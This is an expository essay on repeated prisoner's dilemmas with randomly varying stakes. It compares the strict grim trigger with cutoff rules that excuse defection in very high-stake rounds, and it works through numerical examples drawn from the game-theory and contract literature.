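# Cooperation in repeated games with random stakes: punishing every defection or tolerating some

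## How repetition makes cooperation rational

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can react to what the other did before. Game theorists use repeated games to study cooperation between parties whose promises no court enforces, such as firms that keep their prices up together or states that have signed a treaty. Cooperation can be rational in such a game because a player who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, and that loss can be bigger than the gain from cheating.

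In the standard theory, every round is worth the same. Real rounds often differ, and sometimes one is worth more than everything the players can expect from later rounds. The players must then decide whether to punish every defection or tolerate some. Readers need to understand the theory for equal rounds before they can see why large rounds cause trouble.

### A single round

The stage game, the single round that the players repeat, is here the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In his story, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can confess or keep silent. Each suspect gets a better deal by confessing, whatever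 the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both keep silent.

Silence is cooperation and confession is defection. The payoffs to one player look like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −l |
| Player defects | 1 + g | 0 |

The temptation, g, is the extra amount a player gets by defecting on a partner who cooperates. The loss, l, is what a player loses by cooperating with a partner who defects. Both are positive. Any prisoner's dilemma can be put on this scale by subtracting the payoff for mutual defection from every payoff, then dividing by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A common textbook version pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to the partner, which gives g = 1 and l = 0.5. Theorists usually require g − l to be less than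 1, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 1 + g instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −l if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 0 each, although they would get 1 each if both cooperated.

### The weight of the future

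Suppose that after each round there is a chance of another. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can represent impatience or the probability of a next round, and the choice makes little difference to the mathematics. If the game continues with probability 0.9, and a player values a payoff in the next round at 95% of the same payoff now, then δ is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If δ is only the probability of another round, the expected length of the game is 1/(1−δ) rounds, as Andres (2023) notes in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. That is four rounds when δ is 0.75 and ten when it is 0.9.

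If both players keep cooperating, each receives 1 in every round from the next one on. The present value of these payoffs is the continuation value, V = δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ). V equals 1 at δ = 0.5, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99, so small changes in patience have a large effect on V when δ is close to 1.

### The grim trigger

The strict grim trigger is the bluntest way to put that future at risk. A player using it cooperates until anyone defects, for any reason, and then defects forever. The usual citation is Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), which deals with games in general. John Nash had described the strategy for the prisoner's dilemma some twenty years earlier, in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

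Suppose the partner plays it. A player who keeps cooperating gets 1 now and a future worth δ/(1−δ). A player who defects gets 1 + g now and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

1 + δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + g, that is, when g ≤ δ/(1−δ).

This is the incentive constraint, with the immediate gain from defection on the left and the later loss on the right. Solving for the discount factor gives δ ≥ g/(1+g), so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 when the temptation g is 1, two thirds when it is 2, and 0.9 when it is 9. More complicated plans, such as waiting a few rounds before defecting, don't need a separate check. As long as both players have cooperated, every round presents the same choice as the first, so a defection that isn't worthwhile now won't be worthwhile later.

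In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates the textbook payoffs on either side of the threshold. On the scale used here, cooperation is worth 1.67 and defection 2 at δ = 0.4. Both are worth 2 at 0.5, and cooperation leads by 2.5 to 2 at 0.6. Because the switch is abrupt, Garrido-Merchán warns machine learning researchers that an experiment that finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm.

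Milder punishments sustain cooperation only if players are more patient. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating. Each defection gains the player g at once but loses 1 + l in the next round, when the player receives −l instead of the 1 from steady cooperation. With g = 1 and l = 0.5, the player gains 1 and then loses 1.5, so alternating beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least two thirds, compared with one half under the grim trigger.

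No punishment in this game is harsher than the grim trigger. A player can always defect and get at least 0, so no partner can threaten anything worse than 0 forever. If the grim trigger cannot keep two players cooperating in every round, no other punishment can, which makes it the natural benchmark even for people who would never want to use it. Its severity does no harm as long as nobody slips or misreads the other player and all rounds are alike.

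### Is the threat believable?

A threat deters only someone who expects the other side to carry it out. Ending cooperation forever hurts the punisher too, so the punisher may not go through with it.

Subgame perfection requires strategies to remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including those in which someone has already defected. The grim trigger meets this requirement. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect in every later round, so cooperating alone would bring −l instead of 0 and would not change the partner's later behaviour. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) shows this in a few lines, using the fact that defection is always the best reply to defection. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so repeating it forever is an equilibrium of the repeated game, and neither player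 can gain by abandoning the punishment.

Subgame perfection makes the grim trigger's threat credible only against a change of mind by one player, not against one the two agree on together. After a defection, the punishment leaves each player worse off by 1 per round than if they agreed to forget the matter. If they can renegotiate, they may never carry out a punishment that hurts them both, and a would-be defector who foresees this has less to fear. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. The grim trigger's threat therefore looks weakest between partners who can easily talk.

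### What can happen and what will

The grim trigger supports steady cooperation, but patient players can sustain many other outcomes by similar means. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce are the payoffs of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this with subgame perfection and discounting for two players, and for larger groups under a further condition. They credit Friedman with the simpler version, in which the players respond to a deviation by returning permanently to the single-round equilibrium.

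In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 0, and the range of equilibrium payoffs above it is wide. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can an arrangement where one player averages 1.65 a round and the other 0.005, an example from Garrido-Merchán converted to the scale used here. The second player accepts this because the alternative is 0. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. As Garrido-Merchán remarks, reporting that two players "reached an equilibrium" of this game therefore conveys almost nothing.

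The incentive constraint shows what players can sustain but doesn't predict what they will do. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a paper on people and AI systems playing the repeated game, argues that the equilibrium they reach depends on what each player expects the other to do.

In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when the incentive constraint holds. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, who played the whole repeated game several times with new partners. By their seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round when the constraint held, compared with 14% when it failed. But about half defected immediately even when cooperation could have been an equilibrium, and cooperation rates varied a lot with the payoffs.

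Much of that variation has to do with l, the loss from cooperating alone. The constraint omits l because its derivation assumes that the partner plays the grim trigger. Andres considers a player who is less sure of this. If the partner is equally likely to play the grim trigger or to always defect, opening with cooperation is rational only if g + l ≤ δ/(1−δ), so the loss adds to the temptation to defect. With g = 1 and l = 0.5, the necessary discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and with l = 8 it rises to 0.9. One of the experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection used g = 1 and l = 8, with δ at 0.75. Cooperation was a possible equilibrium there, but very few subjects tried it. Even where the stricter condition held, only 56% opened with cooperation in the seventh game. It seems safest to treat g ≤ δ/(1−δ) as a minimum requirement for cooperation.

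### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

All of this depends on there always being some chance of another round. If both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, whatever happened before, because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since round ten is already settled, neither can use it to reward or punish the other for round nine, so both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Theorists call this backward induction. In the prisoner's dilemma, it leaves defection in every round as the only subgame perfect equilibrium for any known number of rounds, however patient the players are.

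People do not follow the argument fully, but they do respond to the end of the game. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2005), students played either exactly four rounds or a game that continued after each round with probability 0.75, which also averages four rounds. When they knew the end, cooperation fell from 35% in the first round to 11% in the fourth, about the same as in the experiment's single-round games. When they did not know the end, it fell from 46% to 35%. Since the expected length was equal at the start, the gap comes from the open end and not from the number of rounds.

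Theorists have found ways around the problem, most of which change what the players know or what they have at stake. A small doubt about whether the partner is fully rational can be enough to keep two players cooperating until near the end. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) propose that players may place a deposit with a neutral intermediary in each round, who returns the total at the end only to players who never defected. The threat of losing this money deters defection, as the threat of losing future cooperation does in an endless game. For most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas studied in the paper, the scheme can work in games as short as two or three rounds if the players can trust the intermediary.

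The unravelling does not strictly need a last round either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Becker and Cudd's observation that the backward argument can start from any round at which players know in advance that the future will be too small to outweigh a defection. The future can be too small because the game is about to end or because the present round is so large. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, a player who defects in an ordinary round gains 1 and risks losing a future worth 9. In a round ten times that size, the gain is 10, while the future is still worth only 9 if later rounds are ordinary, so even the threat of losing all later cooperation would not deter a defection.

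## Random stakes and the strict grim trigger

Cooperation broke down in the round with ten times the usual stakes partly because every later round had ordinary stakes. If large rounds can recur, players who defect have more future gains to lose. Whether that deters defection depends on how far the largest stake exceeds the average.

Game theorists have studied repeated games in which each round's game is drawn at random since at least the 1980s. Eshel and Weinshall (1988), in *Cooperation in a repeated game with random payment function*, analysed an early version in which a player's result in one game affects that player's ability to take part in the next. They proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the players cooperate in some range of prisoner's dilemmas. The model below has no such link between rounds, so defecting in every round remains an equilibrium, as it was with fixed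 stakes.

### Cooperating in every round

Each round has a random stake s, a positive number that does not depend on earlier stakes or on anything the players have done. Both players see s before they choose. The stake multiplies every payoff in that round, so mutual cooperation gives each player s, a lone defector gets (1 + g)s, the partner who cooperated gets −ls, and mutual defection still gives each player 0. The average stake is μ.

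Suppose the partner plays the strict grim trigger. If both cooperate in every round, each expects μ per round from the next round on, so the continuation value is V = δμ + δ²μ + … = δμ/(1−δ). In a round with stake s, a player who cooperates gets s now and V later, while a player who defects gets (1 + g)s now and nothing later. Cooperating is at least as good when

s + δμ/(1−δ) ≥ (1 + g)s, that is, when gs ≤ δμ/(1−δ).

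The right-hand side is the same in every round, because a large stake today does not change the odds for tomorrow. The left-hand side grows with s. Players can therefore cooperate in every round only if the constraint holds at the largest possible stake, s_max:

g · s_max ≤ δμ/(1−δ), or δ ≥ g · s_max/(g · s_max + μ).

The stakes affect the required discount factor only through the ratio of the largest stake to the average. If the largest is ten times the average, a temptation of 1 requires a discount factor of about 0.91, the same as a temptation of 10 with fixed stakes. Changing the punishment cannot lower this requirement, since none is harsher than the strict grim trigger.

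### An example with two stakes

Let the stake be 1 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05, and let g be 1. The average stake is 0.95 + 1 = 1.95. Cooperation in every round then requires a discount factor of at least 20/21.95, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 when all stakes are equal.

At δ = 0.9 the players cannot quite sustain cooperation in large rounds, because the future is worth at most 9 × 1.95 = 17.55 and defecting in a large round gains 20. At the start of the game, a player who plans to defect in the first large round, against a partner who keeps cooperating, can expect 20.3 in total, only slightly more than the 19.5 from cooperating throughout. But the partner has the same incentive, so both defect in the first large round. Neither earns anything from that round, and the strict grim trigger then ends cooperation forever.

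Let W be the value of this relationship before the first stake appears. With probability 0.95 the round is ordinary, and each player gets 1 and keeps the relationship. With probability 0.05 the round is large, and each gets 0 now and 0 afterwards. So

W = 0.95 × (1 + 0.9W), which gives W = 0.95/0.145, or about 6.55.

That is a third of what full cooperation would be worth. If nothing else ends the game sooner, the first large round comes in round 20 on average, and more likely than not by round 14. Until then the players have good reason to cooperate, because a defection in an ordinary round gains 1 and forfeits a future worth 5.9. Once the trigger has fired, they also lose cooperation in all later ordinary rounds, which they could have kept by excusing the defection in the large round.

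Making large rounds rarer tightens the condition. If the stake of 20 comes with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, the average stake falls to 1.19 and the necessary discount factor rises to 0.94. The temptation in a large round is as big as before, but large rounds now add less to the value of future cooperation. As their probability approaches zero, the necessary discount factor approaches 0.95, and it drops back to 0.5 only when large rounds become impossible.

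The players lose less when large rounds are rare. If a large round has probability 0.01 and δ = 0.9, the relationship under the strict grim trigger is worth 9.1, not far below the 10 it would be worth if every stake were 1. When the condition for cooperation in every round fails, the loss can thus be large or small, depending on how soon the first stake too large to sustain cooperation is likely to come.

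### Stakes with no upper limit

When stakes are drawn from a distribution with a finite mean μ but no largest value, no discount factor δ below 1 sustains cooperation in every round. The future is worth the finite amount δμ/(1−δ). This amount grows as players become more patient, but there is always some chance of a stake so large that the gain from defecting exceeds it.

How much this matters in practice depends on the shape of the distribution of stakes. With g = 1, δ = 0.9 and an average stake of 1, the future is worth at most 9. If stakes are exponentially distributed, so that the probability of a stake above x is e^(−x), a stake above 9 comes about once in 8,100 rounds, and players could reasonably ignore the problem.

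The result changes when the distribution of stakes has a heavy tail, so that rare, very large stakes carry a substantial share of the total value. Suppose the smallest stake is 1/3 and the probability that a stake exceeds x is (1/(3x))^1.5, which again gives an average of 1. Stakes above 9 then come once in 140 rounds and account for 19% of the total value, compared with about 0.1% in the exponential case. Players who expect cooperation to collapse also value the future less, so they defect at smaller stakes. Under the strict grim trigger, they can sustain cooperation only up to a stake of about 6.2, and one round in 80 exceeds that.

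Real stakes presumably have an upper limit, but a limit far above the average helps little. If the largest possible stake is a thousand times the average and g is 1, cooperation in every round still requires a discount factor of 0.999.

### Which payoffs vary

There are other ways to make a game random besides multiplying every payoff by the same stake. The table shows several, using the numbers from the two-stake example. In each, the varying quantity is 1 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05, and everything else stays at 1.

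| What varies | Condition for cooperation in every round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | g ≤ δ/(1−δ) | 0.50 |
| All payoffs together | g · s_max ≤ δμ/(1−δ) | 0.91 |
| Only the temptation | g_max ≤ δ/(1−δ) | 0.95 |
| Only the reward for mutual cooperation | g ≤ δμ/(1−δ) | 0.34 |
| All payoffs of one player | g · s_max ≤ δμ/(1−δ) for that player | 0.91 |
| All payoffs, but players learn the stake after acting | g ≤ δ/(1−δ) | 0.50 |

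Cooperation is hardest to sustain when only the temptation to defect varies. When all payoffs scale together, the chance of large rounds later makes the future more valuable, which offsets some of the current temptation. If an outsider occasionally offers one player a large bribe to betray the other, the temptation rises but future cooperation becomes no more valuable. When only the reward for cooperating varies, the gain from defecting never rises, and only the average reward matters.

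Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions across multiple games*, prove a more general condition that lets benefits and temptations vary separately. They study teams, such as police partners, that face a "good" game, a "bad" game or no game in each period. Cooperation benefits the members in both games, but in the bad game it harms society. For example, officers who back each other up in danger may also cover up each other's bribes. Each game has its own probability p, its own benefit c from full cooperation and its own temptation d, the extra payoff to a member who defects while the rest cooperate. The members' actions do not affect which game comes next, and everyone on the team sees which game it is.

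In the equilibrium that is best for the members, the team cooperates in both games if

max(d_G, d_B) ≤ (p_G c_G + p_B c_B) × δ/(1−δ).

The proof uses a grim trigger. A defector gains the temptation of the present game and loses the benefits of all future games of both kinds, so cooperation in both games requires the larger temptation to be smaller than that loss. Setting c = s and d = gs gives the condition for random stakes. If this condition fails, the team may still cooperate in one of the games, provided the future benefits of that game alone outweigh its temptation. The members must then leave defection in the other game unpunished, which the strict grim trigger forbids.

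A higher benefit in one game therefore supports cooperation in both, while a higher temptation weakens cooperation only in the game where it occurs. Bendor and colleagues conclude that a bonus for good teamwork can also strengthen collusion, whereas a reward for whistleblowers works against collusion more selectively. Breaking up collusion can still damage good teamwork if the members needed the proceeds of collusion to stay loyal.

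They give an example with δ = 0.6 and a benefit of 1 in both games. The good game has a temptation of 1 and occurs with probability 1/4, while the bad game has a temptation of 0.5 and occurs with probability 3/8. The future is worth at most 0.94, which is slightly too little to support cooperation in the good game. Future bad games alone are worth 0.56, which is enough to support cooperation in the bad game. Without intervention, this team would therefore cooperate only in the bad game, where society doesn't want it to.

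A manager who can choose the team's tasks could keep it on one that brings only good games, at twice the original rate, but that future would be worth only 0.75. To make the members cooperate in good games, the manager has to put the team on the task with bad games two thirds of the time, because that task brings games more often. Moving the team there immediately after each good game reduces this share to 7/16, and the members still cooperate throughout.

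This last step drops the assumption that each round's stakes are independent of the previous round's. Future benefits deter defection most when they come right after the greatest temptation. When large rounds cluster together, cooperation should therefore be easier to sustain in a large round at the start of a cluster than in one at the end, even if the long-run average is the same.

### When only one player is tempted

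The stakes of a round can be large for one player and ordinary for the other. Cooperation then survives only if the tempted player's constraint holds, however patient the other player is. If the other player expects the defection, they defect too, because cooperating alone would lose them l without saving future cooperation.

Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda (2009), in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options*, study cooperation when one player is tempted to leave. In their example, each player earns 7 per round for mutual cooperation, 9 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Without an exit, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/4. If one player can leave after any round for an income of 6 per period forever, that player can defect and then leave, so the required discount factor rises to 2/3.

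If the outside income is instead 7.5 or 4.5 with equal probability, permanent cooperation becomes impossible, since 7.5 forever is better than 7 forever. As with unbounded stakes, this is true at any discount factor, however rare the better offer is. But at δ = 0.6, where the constant offer of 6 would have prevented cooperation altogether, the players now cooperate until the better offer arrives, because the prospect of it makes staying in the relationship more attractive.

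Players who cannot leave do not get that benefit from randomness. The player with the outside offer ends the relationship by taking something better, whereas the strict grim trigger leaves both players with 0. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda observe that players who cannot leave must stay through the rounds in which they cannot cooperate, so they need more patience when payoffs vary. They note that the same is true when the discount factor varies randomly and the payoffs are fixed.

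In other settings, the temptation to defect moves between players. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) models a group whose members pay part of their income into a pot and divide it equally. The set of incomes stays fixed, but members' ranks can change from one period to the next. An extra unit of income is worth less to a rich member than to a poor one, so the pot works as insurance. A norm sets what members at each income level should pay, and if anyone departs from it, all contributions stop forever.

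The richest member has the most to gain from keeping the money, so the group can sustain the norm only if that member is patient enough. If nobody ever changes places, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, because the richest member always pays in more than they get back. If there is any chance of changing places, sufficiently patient members can cooperate, and the greater the chance, the less patient they need to be.

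Their formulas show how large the effect can be when two people with incomes of 0.8 and 0.2 and logarithmic utility pool everything they earn. If the two incomes are reassigned at random each period, sustaining this arrangement requires a discount factor of about 0.72. If the two people swap incomes with a probability of only 0.1 each period, it requires 0.92. Cooperation is therefore much harder to sustain when the temptation to defect stays with the same player for longer, even though the total at stake in each period is the same.

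Inequality has a less regular effect. Under norms that Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado class as regressive or proportional, greater inequality in later periods makes cooperation easier or leaves it unchanged, since a rich member has more to lose. Under progressive norms, rising inequality usually makes cooperation harder at first, because the richest member has to pay so much, and easier once inequality is extreme. In their numerical calculations, the norm that requires the least patience can be progressive or regressive, depending on the circumstances.

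### When players learn the stake after acting

If the players must choose before they see the stake, a defector expects to gain gμ and lose δμ/(1−δ). The average stake μ cancels out, leaving g ≤ δ/(1−δ), the condition for fixed stakes. In the two-stake example, a discount factor of 0.5 is again enough, and cooperation can hold even when stakes have no upper limit, as long as their average is finite. Players who commit before seeing the stake can therefore sustain cooperation that would collapse if they saw it first. If they have a partial forecast, the expected gain from defecting must not exceed the expected future loss even at the highest expected stake that a forecast can produce.

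This assumes that each player can tell afterwards what the other did. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that random payoffs can lead people to misjudge a partner's action, and noise reduced cooperation in their laboratory experiment. A stake that multiplies every payoff does not cause this confusion, because a player who cooperated gains if the partner did too and loses otherwise, whatever the size of the stake. But adding a random amount to each payoff can make a bad draw look like a defection, and under the strict grim trigger one such mistake permanently ends cooperation.

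## Excusing defection when the stakes are too high

In the two-stake example at δ = 0.9, no threat could keep the players cooperating at a stake of 20, and under the strict grim trigger, defection at that stake also ended cooperation in later ordinary rounds. The players can keep cooperating in ordinary rounds if they agree beforehand that defecting when the stake is very large is not a violation.

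To excuse defection when the stakes are too high, the players fix an upper cutoff, k. Both cooperate when the stake is k or less and defect when it is higher. Defecting above k does not trigger punishment, so they cooperate again as soon as the stake returns to k or less. If either player defects at a stake of k or less, both defect forever. The strict grim trigger imposes the same punishment for defection at any stake.

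The upper cutoff applies to the stakes of a round, whereas the lower cutoff, j, is the size below which players ignore a defection. Players excuse defection in rounds above the upper cutoff because they cannot prevent it there, so they might excuse a state that abandons its fishing quota altogether in a year of famine. They may ignore small defections, such as a state overshooting its quota by one percent in a normal year, because these do little harm or happen by accident.

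When a defection is excused, both players see that the stake is too high and both defect, so neither exploits the other and each gets 0. They lose the gains from cooperating in that round but can still cooperate in later ones.

### The highest cutoff players can sustain

Let M(k) be the part of the average stake that comes from rounds with stakes at or below k. It is the sum of those stakes, each multiplied by its probability. With stakes of 1 and 20 and a cutoff between them, M(k) is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The other 1.00 of the average stake of 1.95 comes from the large rounds.

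If both players follow the rule, each expects M(k) per round from the next round on, because excused rounds pay 0. The continuation value is V = δM(k)/(1−δ). As before, a player who defects without an excuse gains gs and loses V. The gain is greatest at the cutoff itself, so the rule works if

gk ≤ δM(k)/(1−δ).

Rounds above k need no separate condition, because defection is the best reply to defection and costs nothing later.

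In the two-stake example at δ = 0.9, with g = 1, a player who defects in an ordinary round gains 1 and loses future payoffs worth 8.55, so the condition holds easily. Before the first stake appears, the relationship is worth 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, which is 45% more than the 6.55 under the strict rule but less than half of the 19.5 that cooperation in every round would bring. These figures, and those in the examples below, are calculations made for this text, all with g = 1.

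The best cutoff never does worse than the strict rule. If the cutoff k is at least as high as the largest possible stake, the two rules are the same. If the players cannot sustain cooperation at every stake, the strict rule lets them cooperate up to some stake k, but the relationship ends at the first stake above it. The future is then worth δM(k)/(1−δF(k)), where F(k) is the probability that a stake is no higher than k. If the players instead excuse defections above k, the future is worth δM(k)/(1−δ), which is more, so they can sustain at least the same k and get a higher payoff from it.

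Li and Powell (2018), in *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations*, use the same device in a much more general model, with any number of players and any finite set of states. They start with the agreement the players would like to keep and "chop" out the states in which someone gains too much by breaking it. In those states the players switch to an equilibrium of the single-round game, and nobody punishes them for it.

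Economists who study contracts have found a similar limit. In a relational contract, the parties keep their promises to preserve future business, not because a court would force them to. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes Jonathan Levin's model, in which the discounted future surplus limits the bonus an employer can credibly promise. An employer who owes more than this limit gains by breaking the promise.

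Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, applies this thinking to changing markets. Trading partners have a "self-enforcing range" of market conditions within which each prefers to honour the deal. A hold-up, in which one partner exploits the other's dependence, occurs when the market moves outside that range. Partners can change the range by writing some terms into a contract that a court will enforce, and rely on the threat of ending the relationship only for promises that no court can check. In the game studied here, a court that could enforce cooperation in the largest rounds would make it unnecessary to excuse defection in them.

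### Why cooperation can vanish abruptly

The cutoff appears on both sides of the condition because the largest stake at which the players can cooperate depends on how much future cooperation is worth, which depends on the stakes at which they cooperate. A player who expects the partner to excuse defection in more rounds has less future cooperation to lose and will defect at smaller stakes, and the partner can work this out too.

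Suppose stakes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that M(k) = 1 − (1 + k)e^(−k). At δ = 0.8, cooperation in every round would make the future worth 4, enough to deter defection at stakes up to 4. But if the players excuse defection at stakes above 4, the future is worth only 3.6. If they then excuse defection above 3.6, it is worth 3.5. Repeating this lowers the cutoff by less each time, and it converges to 3.4.

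At δ = 0.75, the same reasoning gives a cutoff that starts at 3, drops to 2.4, 2.1, 1.8 and 1.6, and keeps falling toward zero. Each time the players stop cooperating in some high-stakes rounds, future cooperation loses enough value that they have to stop in more rounds, until no cooperation is left.

The ratio M(k)/k explains the difference. It compares the future value that a cutoff preserves with the temptation players must resist at that cutoff. The ratio is small at very low cutoffs because hardly any rounds count, and at very high cutoffs because the temptation keeps growing while M(k) levels off. For exponential stakes, it peaks at k = 1.79, where it is about 0.298. At that cutoff, the condition requires δ/(1−δ) to be at least 1/0.298, or 3.35, so the discount factor must be at least 0.77.

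Just above that discount factor, the players can cooperate in 83% of rounds, which account for 54% of the total value, but just below it they cannot cooperate at all. The same kind of jump occurs with any distribution in which all stakes are positive. M(k)/k approaches zero both as k approaches zero and as k grows large, so it peaks at a cutoff well above zero, and the players lose cooperation at all stakes up to that cutoff at once. At δ = 0.78, two partners could have a long record of cooperating at stakes up to 2.6 and collecting 73% of the possible value. If the chance of another round then fell slightly and brought δ down to 0.76, they could not sustain cooperation with any cutoff.

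Above the minimum, the problem is instead that too many cutoffs work. At δ = 0.8, any cutoff between 0.88 and 3.4 satisfies the condition. Both players do best with the highest, because it lets them cooperate most, but stopping at 2 is also an equilibrium if each expects the other to stop there. In one of Li and Powell's applications, two people can do each other several favours in each period, and the best agreement caps favours at the highest number that its own future value can support. This cap is circular in the same way, but when more favours are needed, those players still grant favours up to the cap, whereas the players here stop cooperating altogether.

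At the highest cutoff, a player facing a stake of exactly k is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so slight pessimism about the future is enough to make them defect. Players may therefore prefer a lower cutoff. With exponential stakes at δ = 0.9, the highest cutoff is almost exactly 9. Lowering it to 7 reduces the relationship's value by less than 1%, and a player facing a stake of 7 would then gain 7 by defecting but lose future cooperation worth 8.9.

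### How much the excuse is worth

The gain from an upper cutoff depends on how patient the players are and how their stakes vary. Each value in the table is one player's expected total payoff, calculated before the first stake appears. Both rules use the highest stake that players can cover. In a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a stake above x falls as a power of x, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

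| Stakes | δ | Upper cutoff | Value with cutoff | Value under strict rule | Value if cooperation never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 20 (5% of rounds) | 0.90 | between 1 and 20 | 9.5 | 6.55 | 19.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.85 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9.99 | 9.98 | 10.0 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 | 0.70 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 0 | 6.7 |
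| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 | 0.90 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| Pareto, minimum 1/3, exponent 1.5 | 0.90 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 |

Excusing large rounds matters most when players are only moderately patient. With exponential stakes, players can cooperate under the strict rule only if their discount factor is at least about 0.82, and excusing large rounds lowers this threshold to about 0.77. By δ = 0.9 the excuse makes almost no difference, because stakes above 9 are rare.

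In the two-stake case, the excuse is valuable even at δ = 0.9 because large rounds come as often as once in 20, and their stakes are far too high for the prospect of future cooperation to deter defection. If large rounds came only once in 100, the relationship would be worth 9.9 with the excuse and 9.1 without it.

### Heavy tails and infinite means

With a heavy tail, players who excuse very few rounds can still give up a lot of value. For Pareto stakes with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the probability of a stake above x is 1/x², the average stake is 2, and M(k) = 2(1 − 1/k). If D stands for δ/(1−δ), the condition becomes k² − 2Dk + 2D ≤ 0, and the highest cutoff is

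k = D + √(D² − 2D).

At δ = 0.9, D is 9 and the cutoff is 16.9. Only 0.35% of rounds have stakes above the cutoff, but they account for about 6% of the total value. Cooperation vanishes when D is below 2, which means a discount factor below two thirds, because the formula then has no solution. At a discount factor of exactly two thirds, the cutoff is 2 and the players collect half of the possible value. The strict rule needs a discount factor of three quarters.

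When the exponent is 1.5, as in the heavy-tailed example of the previous section, players at δ = 0.9 excuse about one round in 97, and those rounds contain 22% of the value. This loss shrinks slowly as players become more patient. At δ = 0.99, the excused rounds still contain 6% of the value, whereas with exponential stakes there would be practically nothing to excuse. Players may avoid part of the loss if they can scale down their cooperation in a large round instead of abandoning it.

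If the tail is heavy enough, the average stake is infinite. Suppose the smallest stake is 1 and the probability of a stake above x is 1/x. Then M(k) is the natural logarithm of k, which grows without limit. Taken literally, this model implies that the strict grim trigger sustains cooperation at every discount factor, because the expected loss from ending cooperation is infinite and so exceeds any finite gain from defecting. For example, a player with only a 1% chance of another round would still cooperate at a stake of a billion.

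That conclusion isn't useful for understanding real players, because expected value can no longer rank their plans. Cooperating in every future round has infinite expected value, and so does cooperating in every second round. The expected loss from missing one future round of cooperation is infinite, the same as from missing all of them. The incentive constraint compares the immediate gain from defecting with the future loss from punishment, and here that loss is infinite whether the punishment is harsh or mild. Li and Powell avoid this problem by assuming that payoffs are bounded above and below.

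At δ = 0.9, the cutoff condition requires k to be at most 9 times its logarithm, which holds up to about k = 30.9. With that cutoff, the players excuse about one round in 31. At any discount factor below 1, no cutoff works beyond some finite stake, because M(k)/k approaches zero as k grows, even if the average stake is infinite.

Capping the stakes makes their average finite again but doesn't change the highest cutoff, because M(k) depends only on stakes up to k. If every stake above a million is reduced to a million, the average stake is 14.8 and the highest cutoff is still 30.9. Players who use an upper cutoff therefore don't need to know how high the stakes can go, which is usually the hardest thing to estimate about a heavy tail. However, with this cap they get only 23% of the value of full cooperation, and that share shrinks as the cap rises.

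### Needing fewer excuses

Players who play several games together at once may be able to sustain cooperation at stakes that would be too high in any one game alone. A defector then risks losing cooperation in all of the games, and the stakes are rarely extreme in all of them at the same time.

Suppose two players play two copies of the two-stake game side by side at δ = 0.9, with independent stakes, and an unexcused defection in either ends cooperation in both. If the players excuse defections only when both stakes are 20, which happens once in 400 rounds on average, future cooperation is worth 34.2. A player who defects in both games when one stake is 20 and the other is 1 gains only 21, so the players can cooperate in nearly every round with a stake of 20. Linking the games raises the value of each from 9.5 to 19, close to the maximum of 19.5.

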